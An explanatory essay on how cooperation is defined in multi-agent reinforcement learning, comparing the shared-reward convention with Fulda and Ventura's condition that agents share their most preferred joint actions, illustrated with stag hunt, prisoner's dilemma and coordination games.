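# Defining Cooperation Among Learning Agents with Different Rewards

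## What are rewards, joint actions and preferences in a group of learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, every agent acts, receives a number called its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Examples include robots sharing a warehouse floor and trading programs in an electronic market. When researchers call such a group cooperative, they usually mean that every agent receives the same reward. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, proposed a weaker condition, under which agents may receive different rewards as long as they agree on which combinations of actions are best. Comparing such definitions requires a few ideas from reinforcement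 learning and two from game theory, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in detail in their textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### One learner

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. The agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either one action or a probability for each available action.

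The agent aims to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. One can read γ as a weight on the future or, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, as the probability that play continues after each step. The sum stays finite, since rewards of at most r_max add up to at most r_max/(1 − γ). When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

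The discount factor is part of the problem rather than a setting of the learning algorithm, because changing γ can change which policy is best. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that must return to its base. One route goes straight down a steep slope, where the rover is equally likely to reach the base (reward +10) or fall and break (−10), for an expected return of 0. The other route is longer and loses a little reward along the way, but it usually ends at the base. At γ = 0.5, the +10 at the end of the long route is discounted so much that the slope is the better choice. With γ close to 1, the long route is better. An agent's preferences therefore depend on how heavily it discounts future rewards, as well as on the rewards themselves.

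The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), assumes the best possible policy afterwards. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, it earns 1 with probability 0.8 and faces the same choice one step later with probability 0.2. So Q* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q*, which gives about 0.976. Stepping left first and then heading right is worth about 0.79. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state, which here means stepping right everywhere.

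An agent does not start out with these numbers. Q-learning, the algorithm that Fulda and Ventura study, estimates them from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes its estimate Q(s, a) by

α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the agent's current forecast of later rewards. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap each update closes. The estimates converge to the optimal Q-values if the agent is learning alone, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers α slowly enough.

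### Several learners

In a group of agents, each agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own. A joint action is one action from each agent, all taken at the same step. A joint policy is one policy for each agent. The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on the state and the joint action, a discount factor, and a separate reward function for each agent. Littman brought the model to reinforcement learning in 1994 with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He analysed only the case of two agents with exactly opposed rewards, and acknowledged that this restriction rules out considering cooperation.

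Agents can have different interests because each has its own reward function. Albrecht and colleagues use a task in which robots of varying skill levels collect apples on a grid, and a group can pick an apple only if its members' levels add up to at least the apple's level. In one version, every robot receives +1 whenever any robot picks an apple. In another, with the same grid, moves and apples, only the robots that took part in the picking receive the +1, so some robots can gain from an apple while others get nothing.

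Each agent's return depends on every agent's policy, so no agent controls its own best performance. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in their survey of the theory, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason a Markov game needs a different notion of solution from a single-agent problem. Q-learning also loses its convergence guarantee, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

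The simplest Markov game has one state and lasts one step. Each agent picks an action and receives a reward. That reward is its entire return, so the discount factor has no effect. With two agents, the game fits into a table, which is why it is called a matrix game. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and AB means the joint action in which agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B. Each agent earns 4 at AA, 2 at BB, and nothing at AB or BA.

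### What an agent prefers

An agent prefers one joint action to another if the first gives it a higher expected long-run return. The word "prefers" does not imply feelings or intentions here. In the game just described, both agents rank AA first and BB second, with AB and BA tied for last.

In a game with many states, a joint action also affects what comes later, so ranking joint actions requires an assumption about later play. Fulda and Ventura define a joint Q-value for each agent and joint action. It is the return the agent can expect if the group takes that joint action now and from then on follows whichever joint policy suits that agent best. (In their set-up an agent sees only its own part of the state, and they average over the rest.) An agent's most preferred joint action in a state is one with the highest joint Q-value. It is generous to assume that the others will always do what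 suits one agent best, but the assumption is appropriate if the aim is to record what an agent wants, which may be quite different from what it should expect to get.

An ordinary Q-learner stores one value for each of its own actions, rather than a table of values for joint actions. Each value is an average of the joint Q-values, weighted by how often the other agents choose each of their actions. In the game above, if agent 2 picks A half the time, then A is worth 2 on average to agent 1 and B is worth 1. If agent 2 picks A only one time in ten, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 1.8. Agent 1's preferences over joint actions are the same in both cases, and the values differ only because agent 2 behaves differently.

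As Garrido-Merchán notes, Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's game theory textbook begins with a preference relation and treats payoffs as a way to represent it. Reinforcement learning begins with the numbers. These contain more than a ranking, because the size of the gaps between them matters once agents randomise. For example, an agent that can have 2 for certain would take an even chance of 5 or nothing instead, but not an even chance of 3 or nothing. But the numbers have no common scale across agents. Doubling every payoff of agent 2 leaves that agent's ranking and best choices unchanged, so nothing in the model makes a payoff of 4 to one agent worth as much as a payoff of 4 to another.

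### Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality

A single agent's best policy is the one with the highest return. When several agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, so game theorists use weaker standards.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. To check a candidate, we hold the other agents' policies fixed and test whether the remaining agent's best reply earns more than its current policy, then repeat this for each agent. At BB in the example, agent 1 earns 2 and would earn 0 by switching to A alone. The same is true of agent 2, so BB is an equilibrium, even though both agents prefer AA. An equilibrium is pure when no agent randomises. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite matrix game has at least one equilibrium, although in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the only one is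 randomised.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes some agent better off and none worse off. BB fails this test because AA is better for both agents. The test does not measure how evenly the agents divide the payoffs. An outcome that gives everything to one agent passes if every outcome that is better for the other agent is worse for the first. In a game where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, every outcome is Pareto-optimal.

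### Four two-by-two games

Four small games are enough to distinguish most meanings of "cooperation". Each cell of the table gives agent 1's payoff first.

| Game | AA | AB | BA | BB | Best for agent 1 | Best for agent 2 | Pure Nash equilibria | Pareto-optimal joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-reward game | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | AA | AA | AA, BB | AA |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | AA | AA | AA, BB | AA |
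| Two-venue game | 10, 9 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 9, 10 | AA | BB | AA, BB | AA, BB |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | BA | AB | BB | AA, AB, BA |

The common-reward game is the example from above. The stag hunt differs from it only at AB and BA. Each of two hunters chooses between a stag (A), which takes both of them to catch, and a hare (B), which one can catch alone. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts a hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Albrecht and colleagues use these payoffs and observe that B is the safer choice because it guarantees at least 2. Both agents still rank AA first, but agent 1 ranks BA second and agent 2 ranks AB second.

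The two-venue game is a version of the Battle of the Sexes from game theory. Two people want to meet, but one prefers venue A and the other venue B. Each earns 10 for meeting at its own favourite and 9 for meeting at the other's, so both care far more about meeting than about where they meet. AA and BB are both equilibria and both Pareto-optimal, so neither standard determines where to go. There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each agent chooses each venue with equal probability and earns 5 on average, well below the 9 it would get from meeting at the other's favourite.

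In the prisoner's dilemma, A is the action that game theorists call "cooperate" and B is "defect". Agent 1 earns more from B whatever agent 2 does: 5 instead of 3 if agent 2 chooses A, and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 chooses B. The same is true for agent 2. BB is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only joint action that is not Pareto-optimal. Each agent's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates, even though AA yields the largest total reward. Garrido-Merchán uses the same payoffs to compute the average rewards when agent 1 cooperates half the time and agent 2 a quarter of the time. Agent 1 earns 1.375 and agent 2 earns 2.625, so the agent that cooperates more often earns less.

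The word "cooperate" already has several meanings. Zhang and colleagues use "fully cooperative" for settings in which the agents usually share one reward function. Fulda and Ventura require only that any joint action that is best for one agent be best for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is the name of an action, which an agent can take whatever its preferences. In which of these four games are the agents cooperating, and by what test?

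## Why is cooperation usually defined by one shared reward?

Cooperation usually means that every agent receives the same reward for every joint action in every state. By this definition, only the agents in the common-reward game are cooperating. The stag hunt doesn't qualify because the hunters' payoffs differ at AB and BA.

### From the multiagent MDP to the Dec-POMDP

In 1996 Craig Boutilier described the multiagent Markov decision process (multiagent MDP), a Markov game in which all agents have the same reward function. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied learners that repeatedly play a single matrix game. They called the problem cooperative because the agents draw their rewards "from the same distribution, reflecting the utility assessment of all agents". On this wording, the rewards match because they express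 the agents' shared judgement. Read literally, it also allows two agents to receive different rewards in a given round, as long as their average rewards are equal.

In a multiagent MDP, every agent sees the whole state, which is rarely true of robots with cameras, for example. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) drops that assumption. It keeps the single reward function, but each agent receives private observations and must choose its actions using only its own past observations and actions.

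Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Both receive 10 if they both enter the correct door and −10 if they both enter the wrong one, and they are penalized if they split up. Suppose the first rescuer's signal points left and the second's points right. Based on its own signal, the first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from the joint action "both go left", while the second expects −6. They rank the joint actions differently despite having identical rewards, because they have different information. They do agree on how to rank joint policies, which they can compare before any signal arrives.

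### The current default

Thirty years after Boutilier's paper, most work on cooperative learning still starts from a single shared reward. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), which studies whether separately trained agents can work together, and *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both open with a Dec-POMDP. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) uses the multiagent MDP. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) define "fully cooperative" as Rᵢ = Rⱼ for all agents and explain that the purpose is to remove conflicts of interest.

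The convention of defining cooperation by one shared reward has spread to language models. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a group of language-model agents on one collective reward and equates this with the cooperative setting of multi-agent reinforcement learning. The convention also extends to tasks with several objectives. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) gives all agents the same list of rewards, one per objective, and judges the group by a single set of team weights. Each agent can learn its own weights, but these only guide its learning.

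*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that cooperative agents all have the same goal and therefore receive the same reward. That inference depends on further assumptions, as the examples below show. It is most natural when one party owns all the agents. For example, someone who owns every robot in a warehouse has one objective and can give it to all of them. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, describe a designer who controls many agents and, rather than working out the best policy for each, gives each a learning procedure that should find it. The agents aren't free to deviate from the procedure, so the designer doesn't need equilibrium analysis.

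### One planner, one standard

When all agents have the same reward, a planner can treat the group as a single agent whose actions are the joint actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that all agents then have the same Q-values, so ordinary Q-learning applies if one decision maker coordinates everyone. In a multiagent MDP, the best policy for this single agent earns as much as the group's best joint policy, and at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. However, the number of joint actions can be very large. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions.

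A planner for a Dec-POMDP cannot see the agents' private observations while they act, but Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction that works without them. The planner decides in advance how each agent should respond to whatever it may observe, and uses the probability distribution over world states and the agents' histories as its "state". This requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities, which learners usually don't know.

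The reduction to a single planner gives the best result the group could achieve, but it doesn't establish whether agents choosing separately will achieve it. If two joint actions are equally good, a planner can pick either, but two agents may each play their part of a different one and get a worse result. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing and penalty games, learners can miss the best joint action for related reasons.

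The second advantage is that several standards of success select the same outcomes. If each of n agents receives u, total welfare (the sum of their payoffs) is n × u. Any outcome with a higher u is better for everyone, so an outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when u is as high as possible. All three standards select AA in the common-reward game, but they don't all select the same outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. When rewards are identical, it also doesn't matter that payoffs have no common scale across agents, because nobody has to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

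Every optimum is also a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited an agent would raise the shared reward above its maximum. Some equilibria are not optima, such as BB in the common-reward game.

### Splitting one value among many agents

The third advantage of a shared reward is that designers can use a family of algorithms called value decomposition. Designers often have full information during training, for instance in a simulator, but need agents that can act on their own observations afterwards. Value decomposition is one way to train such agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the two best-known methods, Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN) and QMIX, both from 2018.

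Each agent i has a network that computes a number Qᵢ from its own observations and action. A formula combines these numbers into one estimate for the whole team, Q_tot. In VDN the formula is a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Training then works as in Q-learning: the algorithm compares Q_tot with the shared reward plus the discounted best Q_tot at the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. After training, the agents no longer need Q_tot, because each takes the action with its highest Qᵢ. Since raising any term raises the sum, these choices together maximise Q_tot. Researchers call this property Individual-Global-Max. QMIX keeps the property but replaces the sum with a more flexible network, whose weights depend on the global state and which never lowers Q_tot when some Qᵢ rises.

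Neither formula can represent every shared reward. VDN adds the agents' individual values, so its values for AA and BB must have the same total as its values for AB and BA. In the common-reward game, those totals are 6 and 0. If the agents try all four joint actions equally often, VDN's best fit is 2.5 for AA, 1.5 for AB and BA, and 0.5 for BB. Each value is off by 1.5, although AA still ranks first. QMIX cannot represent this game either, because it requires one of agent 2's actions to be at least as good as the other whatever agent 1 plays. Here, agent 2's better action is A when agent 1 plays A and B when agent 1 plays B. Garrido-Merchán makes the same argument with a more extreme table (8, −12, −12, 0), where the best sum is off by 8 in every cell and more data would not reduce the error.

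When rewards differ, there is no single Q_tot to split. In the two-venue game, agent 1's joint values peak at AA and agent 2's at BB, so no pair of choices can maximise both. The Qᵢ in VDN do not represent these individual values, because they are parts of the team's value and need not correspond to anything agent i receives. A designer could add up the agents' rewards, or average them as in team-average reward, and decompose the result, but the algorithm would then maximise a shared reward that replaces the original ones. Garrido-Merchán notes that giving both prisoners the sum of their rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, and asks researchers to report this as a change to the problem.

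Some other training methods also depend on a shared reward. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains two learners to steer a debate among language models, one by selecting which models interact and the other by shaping their behaviour. The second learner's update uses an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, reweighted for the first learner's change of policy. This makes sense only if a good outcome for one learner is equally good for the other.

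The main drawback of a shared reward is that it is hard to work out which agent's actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, list this among the field's key challenges, and Maisonhaute and colleagues observe that each agent's share of the signal shrinks as the group grows. Xia and Herrmann describe "lazy agents", which contribute little but still receive high rewards because of their teammates. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Avalon-M1* points to experiments on StarCraft battles in which agents that shared one set of policy parameters, and learned from the team reward alone, matched methods built to assign credit.

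### Same preferences, different rewards

Requiring identical rewards is too strict in one way. Suppose agent 1 receives r at each step and agent 2 receives 2r + 1. If every episode lasts T steps, agent 2's return is twice agent 1's plus a constant, 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹. The two agents therefore rank all joint policies alike, including those that involve chance, and maximising either return also maximises the other. Yet the definition does not count them as fully cooperative, because their rewards differ.

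The constant matters when the agents can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose they can finish a task now, for r = 1, or carry on indefinitely at r = 0 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Agent 1 receives r, so it prefers to finish. Agent 2 receives 2r + 1, which gives it 3 for finishing, or 1 per step for carrying on. The latter adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so agent 2 prefers never to finish. This disagreement comes from adding 1, not from doubling the reward. If agent 2 kept receiving the extra 1 at every step after the task ended, the agents would agree again.

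Rewards can also differ in other ways without changing preferences. A designer can add γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to an agent's reward whenever the state changes from s to s′, where Ψ is any bounded function of the state. Designers use this method, called potential-based reward shaping, to speed up learning. Over an endless task, the added terms cancel except for −Ψ at the starting state, which no policy can change. Each agent can have its own Ψ, so their rewards can differ at almost every step while their rankings of joint policies stay the same.

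Researchers who define cooperation by identical reward often still train agents on different rewards. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) gives each agent a private bonus for reaching new states, on top of the team reward. Another common method is the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received had that agent taken some default action. In the common-reward game with B as the default, agent 1 receives −2 at AB, because switching to B would have given the team 2, and agent 2 receives 0. Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards leave the pure Nash equilibria unchanged. The identical-reward definition is easier to defend if it applies to the objective the designer uses to judge the group, regardless of the rewards the agents learn from.

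One could also repair the shared-reward definition by allowing for rescaling. If agent 2's reward is always twice agent 1's plus 1, for example, subtracting 1 and halving the result makes the two identical. This would still exclude the stag hunt, because the hunters rank AB and BA differently and rescaling doesn't change a ranking. Shoham and colleagues thought it hard to find natural games, apart from those with identical rewards, in which one joint action is best for everyone. But they required this to hold for the agents' estimates throughout learning. The condition is easier to meet when it applies only to the game itself, and the stag hunt meets it because AA is best for both hunters.

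### Same rewards, different preferences

Identical reward can also be too weak a condition for cooperation, because agents that discount future rewards differently can prefer different outcomes. Suppose joint action AA gives both agents a reward of 1 immediately, BB gives both a reward of 3 two steps later, and anything else gives nothing. Agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and agent 2 has one of 0.9. The later reward is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 to agent 1, which prefers AA, and 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 to agent 2, which prefers BB. The same disagreement occurs whenever one agent's discount factor is below 1/√3, about 0.58, and the other's is above it.

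The agents receive the same reward at every step, but their interests still conflict, much as in the two-venue game. AA gives returns of (1, 1) and BB gives (0.75, 2.43), so both are Pareto-optimal. BB has the higher total welfare, 3.18 against 2, but agent 1 is worse off under it. A planner that treats the group as one agent has to choose a single discount factor, and that choice favours one agent over the other.

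The multiagent MDP and the Dec-POMDP each have one discount factor for the whole group, so identical rewards do imply identical returns in those models, and this example falls outside them. But that result depends on the shared discount factor, so a shared reward function is not enough to establish common interest. Some definitions already allow for this. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), for example, describes cooperative agents as jointly maximising a shared return. The distinction matters little if one designer sets the same discount factor for every agent, but it matters more if different parties build the agents, since each may choose its own and comparing reward functions would not reveal the conflict. Fulda and Ventura compare the joint actions that give each agent its highest long-run return. If each return uses the agent's own discount factor, their test accepts agents with rewards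 r and 2r + 1 in episodes of fixed length and rejects the pair that discounts differently.

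## What does it mean to share only the most preferred joint actions?

Fulda and Ventura call a system of Q-learning agents cooperative if and only if every joint action that maximises the optimal joint Q-value for one agent also maximises it for all the others. The agents may receive different rewards, and they may value every joint action differently except the best ones.

### Joint Q-values and the definition

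The definition uses joint Q-values, not the values that an ordinary Q-learner stores for its own actions. In state s, agent i's optimal joint Q-value for joint action a is

Q*ᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ × the expected value of maxₐ′ Q*ᵢ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over all joint actions. Fulda and Ventura write this out as a sum over all future steps, but the quantity is the same. The maximum is over joint actions, as if agent i chose for everyone from the next step onwards. Agent i's preferred joint policy takes a joint action with the highest Q*ᵢ in every state. Each agent has such a policy, and none can carry it out alone.

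Let Mᵢ(s) be the set of joint actions that are best for agent i in state s. The definition requires any joint action in one agent's set to be in every other agent's set, so the sets must be equal: M₁(s) = M₂(s) = … = Mₙ(s). Fulda and Ventura don't single out any state, so the natural reading is that the sets must be equal in every state.

The formula printed in their definition is slightly different. It uses Q*ᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ), with a subscript on the action. Elsewhere in the paper, this expression stands for the value of agent i's own action. Taken literally, the formula would disqualify even agents with identical rewards. Suppose each agent in the common-reward game chooses A half the time, so A is worth 2 to each and B is worth 1. Agent 1's best action appears in AA and AB, and agent 2's appears in AA and BA. AB contains agent 1's best action but not agent 2's, so the agents would fail the definition.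 Any two agents would fail it unless each was indifferent between all of its own actions.

The subscript is almost certainly a misprint. Fulda and Ventura go on to say that the agents share "a set of mutually-preferred joint actions", and the proof of their main theorem uses joint Q-values. On the intended reading, the condition describes the task the agents face (its rewards, transitions and discount factors) and not their current behaviour, so agents can meet it and still fail to reach the joint action they all prefer.

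### Applying it to the four games

In a one-step game, the joint Q-values are the payoffs. The common-reward game and the stag hunt meet the condition because AA is the single best joint action for both agents. The two-venue game doesn't, because agent 1 does best at AA and agent 2 at BB. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't either, because each agent does best when it defects and the other cooperates. The two-venue game is a version of the Battle of the Sexes, which Fulda and Ventura describe, along with the prisoner's dilemma, as an environment of "conflicting interest". They leave both games for future work.

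These results are a poor measure of how much the agents' interests conflict overall. The two-venue game fails even though an agent loses only 1 out of 10 by meeting at the other's favourite venue. The stag hunt passes even though one hunter can get 3 while the other gets nothing. It would still pass if hunting a hare alone gave a hunter 3.9 and made the other lose 100, because AA would still be best for both. Most of Fulda and Ventura's own test games were of this kind, with a few joint actions that gave both agents the maximum while the rest gave each agent a separate random amount.

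Fulda and Ventura write that the agents' preferences may differ, but their needs "can (and must)" be satisfied at the same time. An agent's "need" here is its highest attainable return. The agents can all get this return together because some joint action is best for everyone, and they must get it together because any joint action that is best for one agent is best for all. In the stag hunt, agent 1 receives 4 only at AA, where agent 2 also receives 4. The "must" applies only to the highest return. A hunter that would settle for 2 can get at least that by hunting a hare, whatever the other hunter does.

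Games that meet this condition also have an established name. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call them no-conflict games, a term they trace to work by Anatol Rapoport in 1966. They state the condition for joint policies instead of joint actions:

argmax_π Gᵢ(π) = argmax_π Gⱼ(π) for all agents i and j.

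Here Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return under joint policy π, and argmax is the set of joint policies that maximise it. If all agents have the same return under every joint policy, these sets are equal, so common-reward games are a special case of no-conflict games. The stag hunt, with the same payoffs as here, is their main example of a no-conflict game without a common reward. In one-step games, the policy and action versions of the definition are equivalent, because a randomised policy maximises an agent's return only if every joint action it might produce does too.

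### Best for everyone implies stable and efficient

A joint action that is best for every agent is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal.

- If agent i alone changes its action, the group ends up at some other joint action. No joint action gives agent i more than a* does, so agent i cannot gain. This is true for every agent, so a* is a Nash equilibrium.
- Any outcome that made some agent better off than a* would give that agent more than its maximum, which is impossible. So a* is Pareto-optimal.

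Randomising doesn't change this, because an average of payoffs is never larger than the largest of them.

The converse is false. BB in the stag hunt is a Nash equilibrium, but both hunters would be better off at AA. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, point out that this loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, two agents repeat a two-by-two game in which the bad equilibrium leaves each of them 2a worse off per round than the good one, where a can be any positive number. With a = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 per agent. Even an outcome that is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal may not be best for everyone. AA in the two-venue game is both, but agent 2 prefers BB.

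A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that gives every agent its highest attainable return. Fulda and Ventura take the concept from Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001). Their general standard of success is weaker. They call a solution "system optimal" if it is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. The two-venue game has two such solutions, while the prisoner's dilemma has none because its only equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal.

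For cooperative systems, Fulda and Ventura narrow the standard to coordination equilibria, and this excludes nothing that was system optimal. If one joint action gives every agent its maximum, then any outcome that gives some agent less cannot be Pareto-optimal: switching to that joint action would help this agent and hurt nobody. In the stag hunt, for example, AA is the only system-optimal solution and also the only coordination equilibrium. (The printed definition of a coordination equilibrium has the same stray subscript. If it compared each agent's own actions while the others' stayed fixed, it would describe any Nash equilibrium, including BB in the stag hunt.)

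### Equal sets or overlapping sets

The proof above requires only one joint action that is best for every agent, even if the agents' sets of best joint actions differ. This suggests a weaker condition, the weak no-conflict condition, which requires that at least one joint action belong to every agent's set. It is close to the condition behind Littman's Friend-Q algorithm, which Shoham and colleagues describe as designed for games where some joint action gives every agent at least as high a payoff as any other joint action would.

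The two conditions can differ only when some agent has more than one best joint action. In the following game, agent 1 (rows) gets 5 at both AA and BB, while agent 2 (columns) gets 5 at AA but 1 at BB.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

Agent 1's set is {AA, BB} and agent 2's is {AA}. Both sets contain AA, so the game meets the weak condition. It fails the strict condition because the sets aren't equal.

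Suppose agent 1 aims at BB. If agent 2 aims at AA, the result is BA and both get nothing. Agent 2 may then learn that agent 1 keeps choosing B, and switch to B to get 1 instead of 0. The agents are now at BB, which is a Nash equilibrium, and agent 2 gets 4 less per round than it would at AA. Agent 1 already receives its maximum, so its own rewards give it no reason to change. It cannot tell that agent 2 is worse off unless it has information about agent 2's rewards.

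Under the strict condition, agents can also fail to coordinate if there are several best joint actions. If AA and BB both gave each agent a reward of 5, agent 1 might aim for AA and agent 2 for BB. But once they settled on either, both would get their maximum reward. Under this condition, an agent that pursues only its own highest return doesn't harm the others by achieving it, whereas in the game above it can.

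The algorithm in *Incremental policy learning* (Fulda and Ventura, 2004) assumes only the weak condition, that at least one coordination equilibrium exists. It also requires the agents to be able to tell whether they have reached one. In the game above, agent 1 could not tell from its own reward, because it gets 5 both at AA, which is a coordination equilibrium, and at BB, which is not. Fulda and Ventura's 2007 definition removes this difficulty by using the strict condition, under which all agents receive their maximum reward whenever one of them does.

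The strict condition also excludes agents that have no effect on each other's rewards. Suppose each agent earns 1 whenever it chooses A, regardless of what the other does. Agent 1's best joint actions are AA and AB, and agent 2's are AA and BA. These agents meet the weak condition, but it would be odd to call them cooperative. They fail the strict condition because each can get its maximum without the other getting anything.

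On the other hand, a single indifferent agent can make a group fail the strict condition. If a third agent with only one action and a constant reward of 0 joins the stag hunt, every joint action, including BB, is equally good for it. Its set of most preferred joint actions is therefore larger than the hunters' sets, and the group is no longer cooperative by Fulda and Ventura's definition. The weak condition gives the more sensible answer here, because nothing has changed for the two hunters.

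A designer who knows all the rewards can sometimes turn weak agreement into strict agreement by breaking ties. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 1, adding one hundredth of agent 2's reward to agent 1's would make AA worth 5.05 to agent 1 and BB worth 5.01. AA would then be the only best joint action for both agents. This changes the task by altering agent 1's reward, but AA still gives agent 1 its highest original payoff. A small change can also break the tie in the wrong direction. If agent 1's original payoff at BB were 5.01 instead of 5, the game would meet neither condition.

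With three or more agents, a best joint action must be common to all of them, not just to each pair. Suppose agent 1 does best at joint actions x and y, agent 2 at y and z, and agent 3 at x and z. Every pair has a best joint action in common, but no joint action is best for all three.

### Agreement over several steps

When a task has more than one step, agents can agree about immediate rewards but disagree about returns. Suppose the group chooses between two joint actions, x and y. Each leads to a further reward one step later, and then the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and agent 1's numbers are listed first.

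| Joint action | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 4.7 |
| y | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3.7, 1 |

Both agents get an immediate reward of 2 from x and 1 from y. But agent 1's return is 2 from x and 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 from y, so it prefers y. Agent 2's return is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 from x and 1 from y, so it prefers x. The system fails Fulda and Ventura's test, which compares long-run returns.

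The result depends on the discount factor γ. Agent 2 prefers x at any γ. Agent 1 gets 2 from x and 1 + 3γ from y, so it also prefers x if γ is below 1/3. In that case, the strict condition holds. At exactly 1/3, agent 1 is indifferent, and only the weak condition holds. Above 1/3, agent 1 prefers y, so neither condition holds.

Comparing rewards one step at a time can miss a conflict between the agents, and it can also suggest one that does not exist. Suppose x gives rewards of (2, 0) now and (2, 5) at the next step, while y gives (1, 1) now and nothing afterwards. The first agent gets a higher immediate reward from x and the second from y, but with γ = 0.9 the returns are (3.8, 4.5) from x and (1, 1) from y, so both prefer x.

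Checking the joint Q-values in the first state is not enough either, because each agent computes its values as if later play will suit it. Suppose x gives no immediate reward but leads to the two-venue game, while y gives both agents 8.5 and ends the task. Agent 1 values x at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it assumes they will meet at venue A, and agent 2 values x at 9 because it assumes they will meet at venue B. Both therefore prefer x to y in the first state. But whichever venue they meet at, one of them gets only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, less than the 8.5 it would have got from y. The conflict appears only in the second state, where their best joint actions differ.

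This problem disappears if every state has a joint action that belongs to every agent's set of best ones. A planner that controls the whole group and maximizes only agent i's return does as well as possible if it takes any joint action from agent i's set in every state. A joint policy that always takes an action shared by all the sets is therefore best for every agent, from every starting state. This holds under both the weak and strict conditions. It also holds if each agent has its own discount factor, since each agent's planner can use that agent's factor.

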